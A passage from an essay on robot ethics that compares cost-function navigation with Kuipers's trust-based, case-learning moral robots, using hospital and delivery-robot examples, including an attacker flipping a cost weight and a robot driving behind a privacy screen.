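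"Uniquely" is probably too strong. If an attacker changes w from 1 to −1 in the hospital robot, the corridor costs 20 − 10 = 10, and the robot seeks the patient out. The damage depends more on what the robot can predict than on whether its ethics is explicit. After this change, the corridor robot crowds people, while a robot that can predict who is about to fall into a hole could, if similarly altered, help to push them in. A separate limit on speed near people would reduce the danger from either robot, provided the attacker couldn't change that too.

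### Norms and trust

*How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) gives the best positive argument for robots that represent moral rules. Kuipers argues that society gains when people cooperate, but cooperation requires trust, and trusting someone means accepting that they could take advantage of you. Social norms, among which he includes morality, discourage people from doing so. He concludes that robots must be able to understand and follow those norms if they are to live among people.

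He uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show what goes wrong otherwise. Two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and three years each if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets four years. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so two prisoners who minimise their own sentences serve three years each instead of one. A delivery robot that minimises its own delay could similarly save time by driving straight at people who step aside, but eventually nobody would trust it enough to share a pavement with it.

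This counts only against selfish costs. Kuipers accepts that a utility function, which is a cost function with the sign changed, could in principle include everyone's welfare, but he thinks such functions are difficult to build. He also writes that robots don't have to be "true moral agents" to follow norms, and that a robot earns trust by consistently behaving as the norms require. A robot with well-chosen path costs could behave this way in an ordinary corridor.

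His reason for wanting more than costs is that the world is too complicated for a short formula. He proposes that a robot store its experience as cases, each with four parts:

$$\langle S,\ A,\ S',\ v \rangle$$

Each case records a situation (S), what the robot did (A), the situation that resulted (S′), and a moral evaluation (v). In a new situation, the robot quickly looks up similar cases and adapts what worked. Later, when it has time, it reviews the outcome and stores another case. Over a longer period, it condenses groups of similar cases into rules.

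The robot that stopped on the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh could have stored a case in which S is waiting at the ramp, A is staying there, S′ is a wheelchair user stuck in the road, and v is "bad". Suppose the robot later waits in front of the only step-free entrance to a clinic. If it stored the ramp as "the only way through for a wheelchair", the old case matches and the robot moves, but if it stored "a concrete slope beside a road", the case doesn't match. With path costs, an engineer has to notice the resemblance and add a cost for both places. In Kuipers's design, the robot is supposed to recognize the resemblance itself, but he lists learning the necessary concepts as an open problem.

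*Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) had earlier also used trust to explain some verdicts in trolley cases. A surgeon who killed a healthy patient to save five others would deter people from having routine operations, and the lives lost as a result could outnumber those saved. A moral choice is partly a signal of how someone will choose in future. The signal is stronger from a robot than from a person because every robot in a fleet may run the same software, so a patient who sees one robot squeeze past a chair learns something about how the others will behave.

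However, trust is an imperfect guide to good design. Kuipers cites an experiment in which people in an emergency followed a robot's bad advice despite evidence that it was malfunctioning. In another study he cites, people judging trolley-style cases blamed humans for making the utilitarian choice and robots for not making it. People might therefore trust a robot that doesn't deserve it, or be disappointed by one that copies the norms they apply to each other.

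### Behind the sheet

Kuipers and Winfield both leave responsibility with people. Kuipers thinks it is unclear whether robots will ever be able to take responsibility in the sense of caring about the consequences for themselves. Winfield holds that people must always be responsible for how robots behave, whether or not the robots have explicit ethics. A hospital can't excuse an injury by pointing out that its robot had a moral module, and the robot's engineers are no more or less answerable if it lacks one.

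The designs may still behave differently in situations nobody planned for. Suppose a patient has collapsed in the corridor and two nurses are holding up a sheet to screen her. The robot's laser scanner detects the sheet as an obstacle and the space behind it as free floor. If the closeness penalty for driving through that space is 6, the corridor costs 20 + 6 = 26 at w = 1. The detour costs 28, so the robot drives behind the screen.

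A privacy principle would stop the robot only if it recognised what the sheet was for, which a vision-language model might well do. The designs also leave different evidence. The first robot would log a path with a cost of 26, which looks like any other trip. A robot that checked a privacy principle could record that it had found nobody's privacy at stake, and an investigator could start by examining that judgement.

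With either design, a simpler safeguard would be for the robot to stop and call a porter whenever a scene looked unlike anything in its tests. Two nurses holding up a sheet would probably trigger a call, but so would the ward's Christmas tree, and porters would have to accept some unnecessary calls.
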